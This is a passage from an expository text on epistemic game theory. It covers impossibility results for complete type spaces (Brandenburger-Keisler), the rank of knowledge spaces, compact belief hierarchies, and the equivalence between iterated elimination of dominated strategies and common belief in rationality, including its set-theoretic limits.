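A type space now assigns each type a nonempty set of pairs, each consisting of a state of nature and a type of the other player. The type space is complete if every such set is the belief of some type. Suppose demand has two levels and Bob has two types. There are then four pairs, so Ann needs 2⁴ − 1 = 15 types to have every possible belief about them. Bob then needs 2³⁰ − 1 types, more than a billion, to have every possible belief about demand and Ann's types. With that many types for Bob, Ann's 15 types are far too few to include every possible belief about demand and his types.

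Even with infinitely many types, Ann and Bob can't both have a type for every nonempty set of the other's types. Suppose Ann has no more types than Bob (otherwise, swap their names). Each of her types has one belief, so she has no more beliefs than Bob has types. By Cantor's theorem, any set with at least two members has more nonempty subsets than members, so some nonempty sets of Bob's types aren't beliefs of hers. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, use this argument to introduce their main theorem. They also point out that the problem arises only when both players must have a type for every such set. If Bob's types are fixed, we can always give Ann enough types.

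The argument does not apply to probability measures because there are fewer of them than sets of possibilities. On a Polish space, countably many events determine a probability measure, so there are no more measures than real numbers. A set of types as large as the real line can therefore satisfy T = Δ(S × T).

No universal space exists if every set can be a belief. We showed that Heifetz and Samet's universal space is complete by adding a type with an arbitrary belief. The same step shows that a universal space here would also have to be complete, which is impossible.

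### The sentence about Ann and Bob

Most of the sets that Cantor's theorem provides have no description in any language. A modeller might therefore ask only that players be able to have every belief that someone could state. Brandenburger and Keisler consider statements in first-order logic, which can refer to all or some of a player's types, specify which types consider which others possible, and be combined with "and", "or" and "not". If the vocabulary is finite or countable, there are only countably many statements, so counting no longer rules out a complete space. Complete spaces exist for statements that don't mention the players' beliefs, because we can assign each describable set to some type. But Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no type space is complete for its own first-order language.

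They leave out the state of nature and consider only beliefs about the other player's types. We can say that a type *sees* the types it considers possible. A type *believes* a set if all the types it sees are in the set, and *assumes* the set if it sees exactly the members of the set. An assumption is therefore a player's strongest belief. The theorem comes from this sentence:

Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

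Let D be the set of Ann's types x such that x sees no type of Bob's that sees x. A type in D believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, since it believes that he has ruled out Ann's actual type. Suppose that some type x of Ann's believes that Bob assumes D. Then x sees only types of Bob's that see exactly the members of D.

- If x is in D, then the types that x sees all see x, because they see every member of D. But by the definition of D, none of them sees x.
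- If x isn't in D, then x sees some type of Bob's that sees x. But this type sees only members of D, so x is in D after all.

Both cases are contradictory, so no type of Ann's believes that Bob assumes D.

In a complete space, however, some type of Ann's would have to believe that Bob assumes D, unless D is empty. A first-order statement defines D, so if D isn't empty, some type of Bob's assumes D. "Bob assumes D" is also a first-order statement, and it is true of that type, so some type of Ann's must assume it and hence believe it.

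Brandenburger and Keisler close this gap by finding a member of D. A type of Bob's is *open* if it sees all of Ann's types. In a complete space, Bob has an open type, and Ann has a type that sees all of his. Completeness also gives Ann a type that believes Bob is open, so Bob has a type that believes that Ann believes this, and Ann has a type x that believes that Bob believes that Ann believes Bob is open. If x weren't in D, it would see some type y that sees x. Since x sees y, y believes that Ann believes Bob is open. Since y sees x, x believes that Bob is open, and so y is open. But then y sees all of Ann's types, so all of them believe that Bob is open, including the one that sees all his types. Every type of Bob's would then be open. This contradicts the definition of the model, which requires each player to have some type that rules something out, so x is in D.

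The proof uses only a few short statements, so the missing belief is easy to locate. At least one of these is true of some type but isn't the assumption of any type of the other player:

- the trivial statement, which is true of every type
- Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong
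- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong

The last statement has to be on the list, because Brandenburger and Keisler construct a space in which only that one causes trouble.

The distinction between assuming and believing is essential. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same infinite number of types, paired one-to-one, and each of Ann's types considers only its partner possible. Then for any nonempty set of Bob's types, Ann has a type that believes it, namely the partner of one of its members. If Bob's types are set up the same way, both players can believe every nonempty set of the other's types, but they can assume only sets with one member.

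Brandenburger and Keisler compare the formal result to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares it instead to Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "it is raining but I don't believe it". Such a sentence can be true, but the speaker can't sensibly believe it. Since Ann never believes that Bob assumes D, "Bob assumes D" is equivalent to "Bob assumes D and Ann doesn't believe it", which has the same form as Moore's sentence. According to *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016), Eric Pacuit also derived the result as a theorem of a hybrid logic, a modal logic with names for individual states.

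Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if the players can use the analyst's own tools, they can think about some statements that they can't assume. This limit applies to spaces that are complete for a given language, so a modeller can avoid it by using a weaker language. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* explicitly defines completeness relative to any chosen collection of predicates.

### The rank of a knowledge space

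Unlike belief, knowledge must be true. A *knowledge space* gives each state of the world a state of nature and each player one of Aumann's partitions. The player's cell always contains the actual state, so the player never rules it out. We can't add a type with an arbitrary belief to such a space, since the belief might be false, so the argument about universal spaces above doesn't apply. *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) gives a different one.

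The *rank* of a knowledge space measures how many orders of knowledge we need to tell its states apart. We first separate states with different states of nature. Then, in each round, we form events from the distinctions made so far, and separate any two states if a player knows one of these events at one state but not at the other. The rank is the number of the round after which we can separate no more states.

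For example, suppose that the email game allows at most two messages, Ann's message and Bob's reply. It then has four states.

| State | Ann considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1: θ₀, no message | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2: θ₁, Ann's message lost | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 3: θ₁, Bob's reply lost | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| 4: θ₁, both messages arrive | 4 | 3, 4 |

The state of nature separates state 1 from the others. In the first round, state 2 separates from 3 and 4, because Bob knows θ₁ only at 3 and 4. In the second round, state 3 separates from 4, because 4 is the only state where Ann knows that Bob knows θ₁. The rank is therefore 2, and allowing each further message raises it by one. The full email game has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal, because any two of its states are separated by some finite round, but no single finite round separates them all.

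A morphism between knowledge spaces preserves the state of nature and maps each player's cell at a state onto that player's cell at the corresponding state. It therefore preserves knowledge of every order, so it can't map two states to the same state if the players' knowledge of some order differs between them. Heifetz and Samet use this to show that a morphism never maps a space to one of lower rank.

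Heifetz and Samet construct a knowledge space of every ordinal rank, using only two states of nature and two players. Any candidate for a universal space has some rank, so there is a space of higher rank with no morphism into it, and therefore no universal knowledge space exists. Ronald Fagin independently proved that spaces of every rank exist, but didn't construct them. In *Hierarchies of knowledge* (1999), Heifetz and Samet construct a canonical space for each ordinal, by analogy with Mertens and Zamir's hierarchy. Brandenburger and Keisler report that Meier extended the nonexistence result to Kripke frames, where beliefs needn't be true.

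### What knowledge lacks

Meier's example for finitely additive beliefs, with its coin and its records of zeros and ones, adapts Heifetz and Samet's spaces. In their version, the players are addicted to alcohol, and the records show the positions at which each is sober or drunk. Both are drunk from some finite position onwards, so Ann can't tell whether Bob stayed sober longer than she did. Her knowledge of finite orders therefore doesn't determine her entry at ω, which shows whether she knows if his final run of drunkenness began at an even or an odd position. The same happens at every later position that has no immediate predecessor, so the construction never ends.

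Heifetz and Samet trace the problem to a lack of *continuity*. Suppose that an observer, Carol, knows that the exchange in the email game has stopped but has no idea when. There is no number n for which she knows that at most n messages arrived. Yet she knows that the number of messages was finite. The events "at most n messages arrived" grow towards the event "finitely many messages arrived", and Carol knows the limit without knowing any of the events that lead up to it. (Knowledge is continuous in the other direction. Someone who knows every event in a shrinking sequence also knows their intersection.)

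If Carol has a countably additive probability measure, her probabilities for "at most n messages arrived" converge to her probability for "finitely many messages arrived", so her beliefs about the events in the sequence determine her belief about the limit. This depends on probabilities having degrees, because Carol could give every event in the sequence a probability below 1 and still be certain of the limit. A record of only her certainties would therefore not determine whether she is certain of the limit, and a record of her knowledge has the same gap. In the drinking example, Ann's probability that Bob's last run begins at an even position would be the sum of her probabilities for the positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, each of which is a limit of probabilities from finite orders.

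When beliefs are sets of possibilities, Ann's beliefs at every finite order may not determine her belief about Bob's whole hierarchy. Suppose that Bob's hierarchy is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, and that each order of Ann's belief covers a longer initial part of it. She might consider possible all sequences with finitely many 1s, or only those whose last 1 is at an even position. Both sets allow every finite beginning, since we can always add a 1 at a later even position, followed by 0s. Her beliefs at every finite order are therefore the same, even though her beliefs about the whole sequence differ. This possibility hierarchy corresponds to many sets, whereas a probability hierarchy corresponds to at most one measure on the infinite product.

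In *The hierarchical approach to modeling knowledge and common knowledge*, Fagin, Geanakoplos, Halpern and colleagues (1999) study when an infinite list of finite orders of belief completely describes what players believe. They contrast the economists' probability distributions with the sets of worlds that computer scientists usually use. They give several necessary and sufficient conditions for the list to be complete, one of which is satisfied by probabilities. For other kinds of belief, whether the list is complete may depend on how rich the states in the underlying space are. Lorini (2019) constructs a universal model for epistemic logic without building the orders one by one, starting instead from the agents' belief bases, the collections of statements they explicitly believe.

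### Restricting beliefs to compact sets

A modeller can restore the match between hierarchies and types by allowing only compact sets as beliefs. Mariotti, Meier and Piccione (2005), in *Hierarchies of Beliefs for Compact Possibility Models*, follow the constructions of Mertens and Zamir and of Brandenburger and Dekel. They take all hierarchies of compact sets that satisfy common knowledge of coherence, and show that these correspond exactly to the compact sets of pairs of a state of nature and the other players' types. With two players, this gives

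T = K(S × T),

where K(X) is the space of nonempty compact subsets of X. The resulting space is universal for possibility models that are compact and continuous. Mariotti (2003), in *Hierarchies of Compact Beliefs and Rationalizable Behavior*, had earlier used such hierarchies for players' beliefs about one another's strategies.

If S = {0, 1}, the restriction excludes nothing at finite orders, because the 63 second-order beliefs and the 2¹²⁶ − 1 third-order beliefs are all finite sets, and finite sets are compact. The restriction matters only for beliefs about complete hierarchies. A set of complete hierarchies is compact if it contains every hierarchy that, for each finite order, agrees with some member of the set up to that order. So a player may rule out a hierarchy only if, up to some finite order, it agrees with none of the hierarchies the player considers possible.

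Requiring the sets to be compact closes the gap in the example with zeros and ones. Ann considers every finite beginning possible, so she must consider every infinite sequence possible, including those with infinitely many ones. In general, her beliefs of finite order determine a single compact set, made up of all the combinations that none of these beliefs excludes. The argument from Cantor's theorem also no longer applies, because a sequence of finite sets is enough to specify any compact set, so there are no more compact sets than real numbers.

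Requiring beliefs to be compact sets rules out some reasonable beliefs. Carol considers every finite number of messages possible, and as the number grows, Ann's and Bob's hierarchies approach those of players who have common certainty of θ₁. If Carol's belief has to be compact, she must also consider common certainty possible, even though she knows that the exchange stopped. This problem doesn't arise with probabilities, because she can give each finite number positive probability and the limit probability zero.

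Brandenburger and Keisler construct a complete space for compact sets without using hierarchies. They treat each player as uncertain about the other's strategy as well as the other's type, and use the infinite sequences of zeros and ones as types. With the usual notion of closeness, these sequences form the *Cantor space*, which has a continuous map onto every compact metric space. One such map assigns to each of Ann's types a compact set of pairs, each made up of a strategy and a type of Bob's, and every such compact set is assigned to at least one of her types. Another map does the same for Bob.

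This space avoids the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox because the players can't assume D. The complement of D, which contains the types of Ann's that see some type of Bob's that sees them, is compact. But D isn't compact, because if it were, the contradiction would return. The language has the same limit. Brandenburger and Keisler show that the space is complete for all statements built with "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but without "not". The players can therefore express the statement that Ann considers it possible that Bob's assumption is right, but not its negation. Whether a modeller can do without negation depends on what the players need to think about. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether some logic can express rationality and belief in rationality, have complete models for every game, and yield the familiar solution concepts.

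### Sets of probabilities and limits on depth

Ahn's hierarchies can represent doubt about which probabilities are right because they have a compact set of probability measures at each order. If Ann thinks her market research is only roughly right, her first-order belief might be the whole interval [0.6, 0.8]. In the earlier example with this interval, each player's belief was a single number in it.

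Ahn shows that this universal space contains both the standard universal type space and the universal space of compact possibility models. An ordinary probabilistic belief corresponds to a set containing one measure, and a set of possibilities C corresponds to the set of all measures that give C probability 1. For example, {1} becomes certainty of high demand, and {0, 1} becomes the whole interval [0, 1] of probabilities of high demand. Mertens and Zamir's lemma shows why projection is the right substitute for the marginal. If we take the marginals on the first coordinate of all measures on a compact set of pairs, we get exactly the measures on the projection of that set.

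De Vito's *Three Essays on Epistemic Game Theory* (2010) generalizes the construction under very mild restrictions on S and on the players' beliefs. Ahn's space is a special case. De Vito also proves that a universal, complete possibility structure exists for any space of basic uncertainty. "Complete" here can't mean that every set is a belief, because Cantor's theorem rules that out however general S is.

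Another solution is to limit how far the players can reason about one another. Fukuda (2024), in *The existence of universal qualitative belief spaces*, constructs a universal space for qualitative beliefs, for knowledge and for several kinds of probabilistic belief, once the modeller has specified the possible depth of the players' reasoning. When beliefs are qualitative, this depth can go beyond all finite orders to an infinite ordinal. This approach restricts the depth of reasoning rather than the shape of the sets, so Carol can keep her belief that the exchange stopped.

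Fixing the depth resolves the conflict with Heifetz and Samet's result because a map into the universal space can then merge states that differ only beyond that depth. Meier's bound on expressions resolved the conflict for finitely additive beliefs in the same way. Studying deeper reasoning requires a new bound and a different universal space.

In *The Hierarchical construction of a universal qualitative belief space* (2025), Fukuda builds the universal space from the hierarchies that occur in some qualitative belief space, as Heifetz and Samet did for probabilities. He proves that these hierarchies are exactly the coherent ones. Heifetz and Samet had shown by counterexample that, for countably additive probabilities on a general measurable space, a coherent hierarchy may not occur in any type space.

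## Common belief in rationality as a shrinking set

When the players know all the payoffs of a game, they may still not know what the others will do. We can then take the other player's strategies as the basic uncertainty, so that each of Ann's types is a probability measure over Bob's strategies and types, and each of Bob's types is a measure over hers. A player's strategy and type together form a *strategy-type pair*. The pair is *rational* if the strategy maximizes the player's expected payoff given the type's belief about what the other player will do. Let R₁ be a player's set of rational pairs, and for each m ≥ 1 let

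Rₘ₊₁ = the pairs in Rₘ whose type is certain that the other player's pair is in the other player's Rₘ.

The intersection of all these sets, R∞, contains the pairs that satisfy *rationality and common belief in rationality*, where "belief" means certainty.

### A game worked through

Ann chooses U or D, and Bob chooses L, C or R. (Bob's strategy R is unrelated to the numbered sets.) Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

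| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

If Ann gives R probability r, she expects 1 − r from U and 2r from D, so D is a best reply only if r is at least 1/3. If Bob gives D probability d, he expects 3d from L, 2 − d from C and 1 − d from R. His expected payoff from C is always 1 more than from R, and L is a best reply only if d is at least 1/2.

No belief makes R a best reply, so R doesn't occur in R₁. In R₂, Ann is certain that Bob is rational, so r = 0 and D drops out. In R₃, Bob is certain that Ann's pair is in R₂, so d = 0 and L drops out, leaving U and C.

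A small type space shows what happens to the pairs themselves. Ann has three types and Bob has two:

- a is certain of (C, b)
- a′ is certain of (R, b)
- a″ is certain of (L, b′)
- b is certain of (U, a)
- b′ is certain of (D, a′)

| Set | Ann's pairs | Bob's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ | (U, a), (D, a′), (U, a″) | (C, b), (L, b′) |
| R₂ | (U, a), (U, a″) | (C, b), (L, b′) |
| R₃ | (U, a), (U, a″) | (C, b) |
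| R₄ and later | (U, a) | (C, b) |

Type a′ drops out at the second order because she is certain that her opponent chooses irrationally. Type b′ is certain of facing a′, so he drops out at the third, and a″, who is certain of facing b′, drops out at the fourth. By then the strategies have already been narrowed to U and C, so the sets of types can keep shrinking after the sets of strategies have stopped.

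### Eliminating dominated strategies

We can find the same solution without any types. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and a random mixture of strategies can dominate in the same way. In the game above, C strictly dominates R. Once R is removed, U strictly dominates D, because U gives a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against both L and C. Once D is also removed, C strictly dominates L.

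The two methods agree because, in a finite game, a strategy is never a best reply exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. A strictly dominated strategy is clearly never a best reply. For the converse, *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* adapts an argument of David Pearce's. Suppose a strategy s of Ann's is never a best reply. In an auxiliary game, Ann picks a strategy, an adversary picks one of Bob's, and the adversary pays her the amount by which her choice does better than s. This game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which Ann earns a positive amount on average because some strategy does better than s against the adversary's mixture. The adversary can't reduce this amount by switching, so Ann's mixture beats s by at least that much against every strategy of Bob's and therefore strictly dominates it.

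The equivalence theorem for finite games goes back to Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988). In the version given in *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013), a combination of strategies is rationalizable exactly when some finite type space has a state at which the players choose those strategies and there is common belief in rationality.

For one half of the theorem, we show that only surviving strategies occur in R∞, whatever the type space. This follows by induction, because a type that is certain the other player's pair is in Rₘ gives probability 1 to the strategies that survive m rounds of elimination. For the other half, we build a type space for the game. Every surviving strategy s is a best reply to some belief about the other player's surviving strategies. We give s its own type, which holds this belief and is certain that each of the other player's strategies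 is paired with its own type. A player whose pair consists of a surviving strategy and its type is rational and certain that the other player's pair has the same form, so all such pairs are in R∞.

### Why the type space matters

The theorem allows a different type space for each game. If we fix the type space first, R∞ may contain fewer strategies. *Iterated Dominance Revisited* (Friedenberg and Keisler, 2020) illustrates this with the following game.

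| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 4, 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

Elimination removes R and then D, leaving U and M for Ann and L and C for Bob. Suppose each player has only one type. Ann's type is certain that Bob plays L, and Bob's type is certain that Ann plays U. Then only U and L occur in R∞. M isn't rational for Ann, because she has no type that considers C possible. Now suppose we add a second type for each player. Ann's new type is certain that Bob plays C and has his new type, and Bob's new type is certain that Ann plays M and has her new type. Then M and C also occur in R∞.

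A type space can even leave R∞ empty. In the first game, suppose Ann's only type is certain that Bob plays R. She is then certain that Bob is irrational, so she has no pair in R₂. Bob can't be certain that her pair is in an empty set, so he has no pair in R₃.

Friedenberg and Keisler distinguish two ways to read the theorem. An analyst who doesn't know what the players believe can collect the predictions from all type spaces, and these are exactly the strategies that survive elimination. But the players are commonly certain of the restrictions built into their own type space, so other type spaces are irrelevant to them. To explain why they would regard every surviving strategy as reasonable, we need a single type space with enough types. Friedenberg and Keisler argue that we can't use the one we built to fit the game, because we used the surviving strategies to construct it and the justification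 for elimination would be circular.

Tan and Werlang used Mertens and Zamir's universal space instead. They stated, without proof, that the strategies in its Rₘ are exactly those that survive m rounds, and that the strategies in R∞ are exactly those that survive all rounds. Later authors worked out the proof and found that it needs only a few properties of the universal space, mainly completeness.

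### Complete spaces and spaces with every hierarchy

When the basic uncertainty is about strategies, completeness means that every probability measure over the other player's strategies and types is the belief of some type. This differs from requiring the space to contain every belief hierarchy, because completeness concerns only beliefs about types in the space. If Bob has no type with a certain hierarchy, Ann can't have a belief that gives probability 1 to that hierarchy, and completeness doesn't require her to have one.

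In *When do type structures contain all hierarchies of beliefs?*, Friedenberg (2010) studied whether completeness can show that a type space contains every hierarchy without an analyst having to write the hierarchies out. The resulting theorem, which De Vito later extended, states that a complete type space contains every hierarchy if its sets of types are compact and its belief maps are continuous. If the sets are only Polish, the space contains every belief of finite order.

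To see why, take any hierarchy that Ann might have, and let Kₘ be the set of her types that agree with it up to order m. Suppose we have shown that Bob has a type for every possible list of beliefs up to order m. We can choose one such type for each list and use the chosen types to turn the hierarchy's belief of order m + 1 into a measure over Bob's strategies and types. By completeness, one of Ann's types has this measure as its belief, so Kₘ₊₁ isn't empty. We can choose Bob's types measurably because the sets are assumed to be Polish.

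The sets Kₘ shrink as m grows, and any type with the whole hierarchy of beliefs in rationality must belong to all of them. If the sets of types are compact and the belief maps are continuous, each Kₘ is compact, so they have a type in common as long as none of them is empty. Without compactness and continuity, their intersection may be empty.

De Vito's 2024 extension covers the conditional beliefs that players need in games with several moves. Friedenberg and Keisler note that the known justifications of extensive-form rationalizability, a solution concept for such games, also depend on rich type spaces.

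The same argument applies to rationality. In a complete type space, the strategies that occur in Rₘ are exactly those that survive m rounds of elimination. If the space is also compact and continuous, the strategies that occur in R∞ are exactly those that survive all rounds.

### How the intersection becomes empty

A game is *non-trivial* if no player has a strategy that is a best reply to every belief. Both games above are non-trivial. Friedenberg and Keisler prove that every non-trivial finite game has a complete type space in which R∞ is empty, even though every Rₘ contains exactly the strategies that survive m rounds. The sets of types are Polish and the belief maps are continuous, so compactness is the only one of Friedenberg's conditions that fails.

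In the first game, their construction makes each type an infinite sequence of whole numbers, n₀, n₁, n₂ and so on. The number n₀ specifies which strategies are best replies for the type. For Ann, 0 means only U, 1 means only D, and any larger number means that U and D tie. The number n₁ specifies how long the type remains as the sets shrink. If n₀ is 0 and n₁ is 5, for instance, the type's pair with U is in R₅ but not in R₆. Types for which D is a best reply drop out after R₁ whatever n₁ is, because elimination has removed D by then.

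We now have to give these types their beliefs. The types of Ann's with n₀ = 0 and n₁ = 5 must between them hold every belief that meets three conditions:

- U is the only best reply to it.
- It is certain that Bob's pair is in R₄.
- It isn't certain that Bob's pair is in R₅.

There are enough types to cover every belief that meets the three conditions, because the rest of the sequence can still vary. These beliefs form a nonempty Polish space, and the set of all infinite sequences of whole numbers has a continuous map onto every such space. Every other group of types gets its beliefs in the same way.

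For the type space to be complete, these groups must cover every belief. The only belief they could miss is one that is certain of Rₘ for every m. But every type has a finite second number, so each of Bob's pairs eventually drops out of his sets Rₘ, which shrink to the empty set. By countable additivity, no probability measure can give all of these sets probability 1, so no such belief exists and the groups cover every belief.

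No type in the space satisfies common belief in rationality, so no player can be certain of facing one that does, and completeness doesn't require a type with that certainty. Yet the missing hierarchies are very simple. In one, Ann is certain that Bob plays C, that he is certain she plays U, that he is certain that she is certain he plays C, and so on. A type space with one type for each player contains this hierarchy.

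U survives every round. For each m, Rₘ contains the pair of U with every type that has n₀ = 0 and a second number of at least m. Such types exist for every m, but no single type meets this condition for every m, because no whole number is at least as large as all of them. The email game lacked a limiting type for a similar reason.

A compact type space can still have an empty R∞. Friedenberg and Keisler match the sequences of whole numbers one-to-one with the sequences of zeros and ones, in a way that preserves events in both directions. Relabelling the types this way makes the type space compact but the belief maps discontinuous. The types keep the same hierarchies, so R∞ is still empty. Friedenberg and Keisler conclude that apparently technical assumptions about a type space can be substantive assumptions about how the players reason.

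### A sufficient condition, and a limit of set theory

They also give a condition that doesn't involve topology. If a type space contains every hierarchy that occurs in some finite type space, then the strategies in R∞ are exactly those that survive elimination. The proof uses the finite type space we built to fit the game. Whether a strategy-type pair belongs to its type space's Rₘ depends only on the strategy and the type's first m orders of belief, so the same strategy paired with any other type that has the same hierarchy also belongs. The condition is weaker than containing every hierarchy. Friedenberg and Keisler construct a type space that satisfies it but excludes hierarchies like those in the email game.

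If the sets of types needn't be Polish, completeness may not guarantee even all second-order beliefs. Friedenberg and Keisler show that if the usual axioms of set theory (Zermelo-Fraenkel with the axiom of choice, or ZFC) are consistent, they can't prove that every complete type space with continuous belief maps contains every second-order belief.

The argument depends on whether length can be extended to a countably additive measure on all subsets of [0, 1]. ZFC can't prove that such a measure exists, even if shifting a set is allowed to change its measure. Suppose there is none, and suppose there are as many types as real numbers and every set of types is an event. Every probability measure on these types gives probability 1 to some countable set. There are only as many such measures as real numbers, so we can give each a type, which makes the space complete. But none of Ann's types then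 has a uniform belief over [0, 1] about Bob's probability for U, because the uniform distribution gives probability zero to every countable set.

### Games with infinitely many strategies

When the players have infinitely many strategies, elimination may have to continue after all the finite rounds, as Barton Lipman observed in 1994. We then number the rounds with ordinals, as in Heifetz and Samet's procedure for removing hierarchies.

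The following game is a case of an example in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*. Ann and Bob each choose a whole number. We list all the even numbers first and then all the odd ones:

0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …

A player receives 1 if their number comes later in the list than the other player's, and 0 otherwise. Ann can bring her chance of winning as close to 1 as she likes by choosing a number far enough along the list, so a number is a best reply only if she is certain that Bob's number comes before it.

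Nothing comes before 0, so the first round eliminates it. The second round eliminates 2, the third eliminates 4, and so on. The number 1 survives every finite round, since some even numbers are always left for Ann to expect. After all the finite rounds no even numbers remain, so round ω + 1 eliminates 1. Each round after that eliminates the next odd number, and none is left after round ω + ω.

Common belief in rationality rules out 1 without any transfinite rounds. In the universal type space, for every m, Ann has a type whose pair with 1 is in Rₘ, because she can be certain that Bob chooses a large enough even number. But no single type has its pair with 1 in every Rₘ, because such a type would be certain of every Rₘ and therefore, by countable additivity, of R∞, where no even number occurs. A type has one belief for all orders, whereas the elimination procedure can justify a strategy with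 a different belief in each round.

Every strategy in R∞ is a best reply to a belief that gives probability 1 to the other player's strategies in R∞, so the strategies in R∞ survive any number of rounds of elimination. It is harder to show the converse, that every surviving strategy occurs in R∞.

If the strategy sets are compact and the payoffs continuous, the finite rounds are enough. Suppose that s survives all of them, and let μₘ be a belief that justifies s in round m. By compactness, a subsequence of these beliefs converges to a belief μ. The set of strategies that survive each round is closed, so μ gives all these sets probability 1, and by continuity s is a best reply to μ. Eliminating strategies that are never best replies, eliminating dominated strategies, and requiring common belief in rationality then all leave the same strategies.

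Without compactness, eliminating dominated strategies can give a different result from eliminating strategies that are never best replies. To survive the second method, a strategy must be a best reply among all the original strategies. Arieli (2010), in *Rationalizability in continuous games*, studied this method in games with Polish strategy sets and bounded, continuous payoffs. Arieli proved that elimination ends at or before the first uncountable ordinal, that no smaller bound holds for all such games, and that the surviving strategies are exactly those consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality.

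### Choosing a belief for every strategy

In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (December 2025), Zoble extends Arieli's equivalence and looks for its limits. Zoble describes rationalizability as a debate about a strategy s. The proponent names a belief to which s is a best reply, together with a set of the other player's strategies that has probability 1 under that belief. The challenger picks any strategy from this set, and the proponent must justify it in the same way. The proponent loses if they fail to justify a strategy and wins if the debate never ends.

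In the first game of this section, a proponent of L must name a belief that gives D a probability of at least 1/2, so the challenger can pick D. To justify D, the proponent must give R a probability of at least 1/3, so the challenger can pick R, which no belief justifies. A proponent of U can name a belief that gives C probability 1, defend C with a belief that gives U probability 1, and alternate between these two answers forever.

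A complete plan for the proponent contains a belief for s, a belief for every strategy the challenger may pick next, and so on, which is almost a belief hierarchy. To turn it into one, let μ(x) be the belief that the plan assigns to strategy x. Ann's second-order belief is then the distribution of the pair (x, μ(x)) when x is drawn from her belief about Bob's strategies. For this distribution to exist, μ must be measurable. It always is in a finite game, but in an infinite game it may be impossible to choose the beliefs in a measurable way.

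Zoble isolates the assumption that the proof needs and calls it the *measure extension axiom*. It applies to any set A of pairs from two Polish spaces. If a probability measure on the first space gives the projection of A probability 1, then it is the marginal of some measure on pairs that gives A probability 1. Mertens and Zamir's Lemma 2.12 is the same result for compact sets. The result is also a theorem for *analytic* sets, the subsets of Polish spaces that are continuous images of Polish spaces.

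Zoble uses this theorem to prove the equivalence when every strategy has a compact neighbourhood and the payoffs are bounded and are pointwise limits of sequences of continuous functions. Such payoffs may have jumps, as in price competition where whichever of two firms charges less gets all the customers. The main step is to show that the surviving strategies form an analytic set even when elimination takes uncountably many rounds.

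For more complicated payoffs, Zoble adds an axiom about infinite games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers. *Projective determinacy* states that one player has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning sequences is projective, meaning that we can build it from a Borel set by taking finitely many projections and complements. Under this axiom, the equivalence holds for all bounded projective payoffs on Polish strategy sets. A weaker form is enough for all bounded Borel payoffs.

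### Games in which the equivalence fails

If payoffs are unrestricted, ZFC implies that the equivalence fails for some game. By the axiom of choice, there is a set A in [0, 1] that has no length. Zoble constructs a symmetric game in which each strategy in A is a best reply only to certainty that the other player chooses 1. Each of the remaining strategies in [0, 1] is a best reply only to the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Some strategies outside [0, 1] are never best replies, but do better than those in [0, 1] against all other beliefs. Every strategy in [0, 1] is therefore rationalizable.

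Suppose Ann chooses a strategy outside A, so her belief about Bob's strategy is uniform, and suppose she is certain he is rational. She is then certain that his belief is uniform exactly when his strategy lies outside A. Her type assigns a probability to the event that his belief is uniform, so it would also determine a length for A. But A has no length, so no type of Ann's can have these beliefs.

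A second counterexample avoids such an irregular set of strategies, but it assumes the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that every infinite set of real numbers is countable or as large as the real line. In this game, strategy 0 is a best reply only to the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and each x in (0, 1] is a best reply only to certainty that the opponent plays a single strategy φ(x). If Ann chooses 0 and is certain that Bob is rational, her second-order belief yields a measure on the pairs (x, φ(x)) under which x is uniformly distributed.

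Zoble uses the continuum hypothesis to choose φ so that no such measure exists. A set is *meager* if it is a countable union of sets that aren't dense in any interval, and φ is defined so that each meager set contains φ(x) for only countably many x. Every probability measure on [0, 1] gives probability 1 to some meager set, so any probability measure on the pairs (x, φ(x)) gives probability 1 to a countable set of these pairs, and x can't be uniformly distributed. In this game, the set of strategies paired with the beliefs that justify them is *universally measurable*, meaning that every probability measure assigns it a probability once we disregard sets of probability zero.

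The equivalence holds in every game with bounded payoffs and Polish strategy sets only if every set of real numbers is measurable. This contradicts the axiom of choice, so Zoble works in a set theory that keeps only a weaker form of choice. There the equivalence follows from the *axiom of real determinacy*, which states that in every infinite game where two players take turns naming real numbers, one of them has a winning strategy.

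A weaker axiom, the *measurable uniformization principle*, is also enough. Under this principle, if Aₓ is a nonempty set of real numbers for each x in a set of positive length, then there is a Borel function f such that f(x) is in Aₓ for almost every x. Zoble proves that this principle is equivalent to the measure extension axiom. Both are equivalent to a general version of the theorem about rationalizability, in which any relation between strategies and beliefs may replace "is a best reply to".

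The assumption that the equivalence holds for every game is consistent if and only if the assumption that an *inaccessible cardinal* exists is consistent. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that we can't reach from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets.

### Matching with externalities

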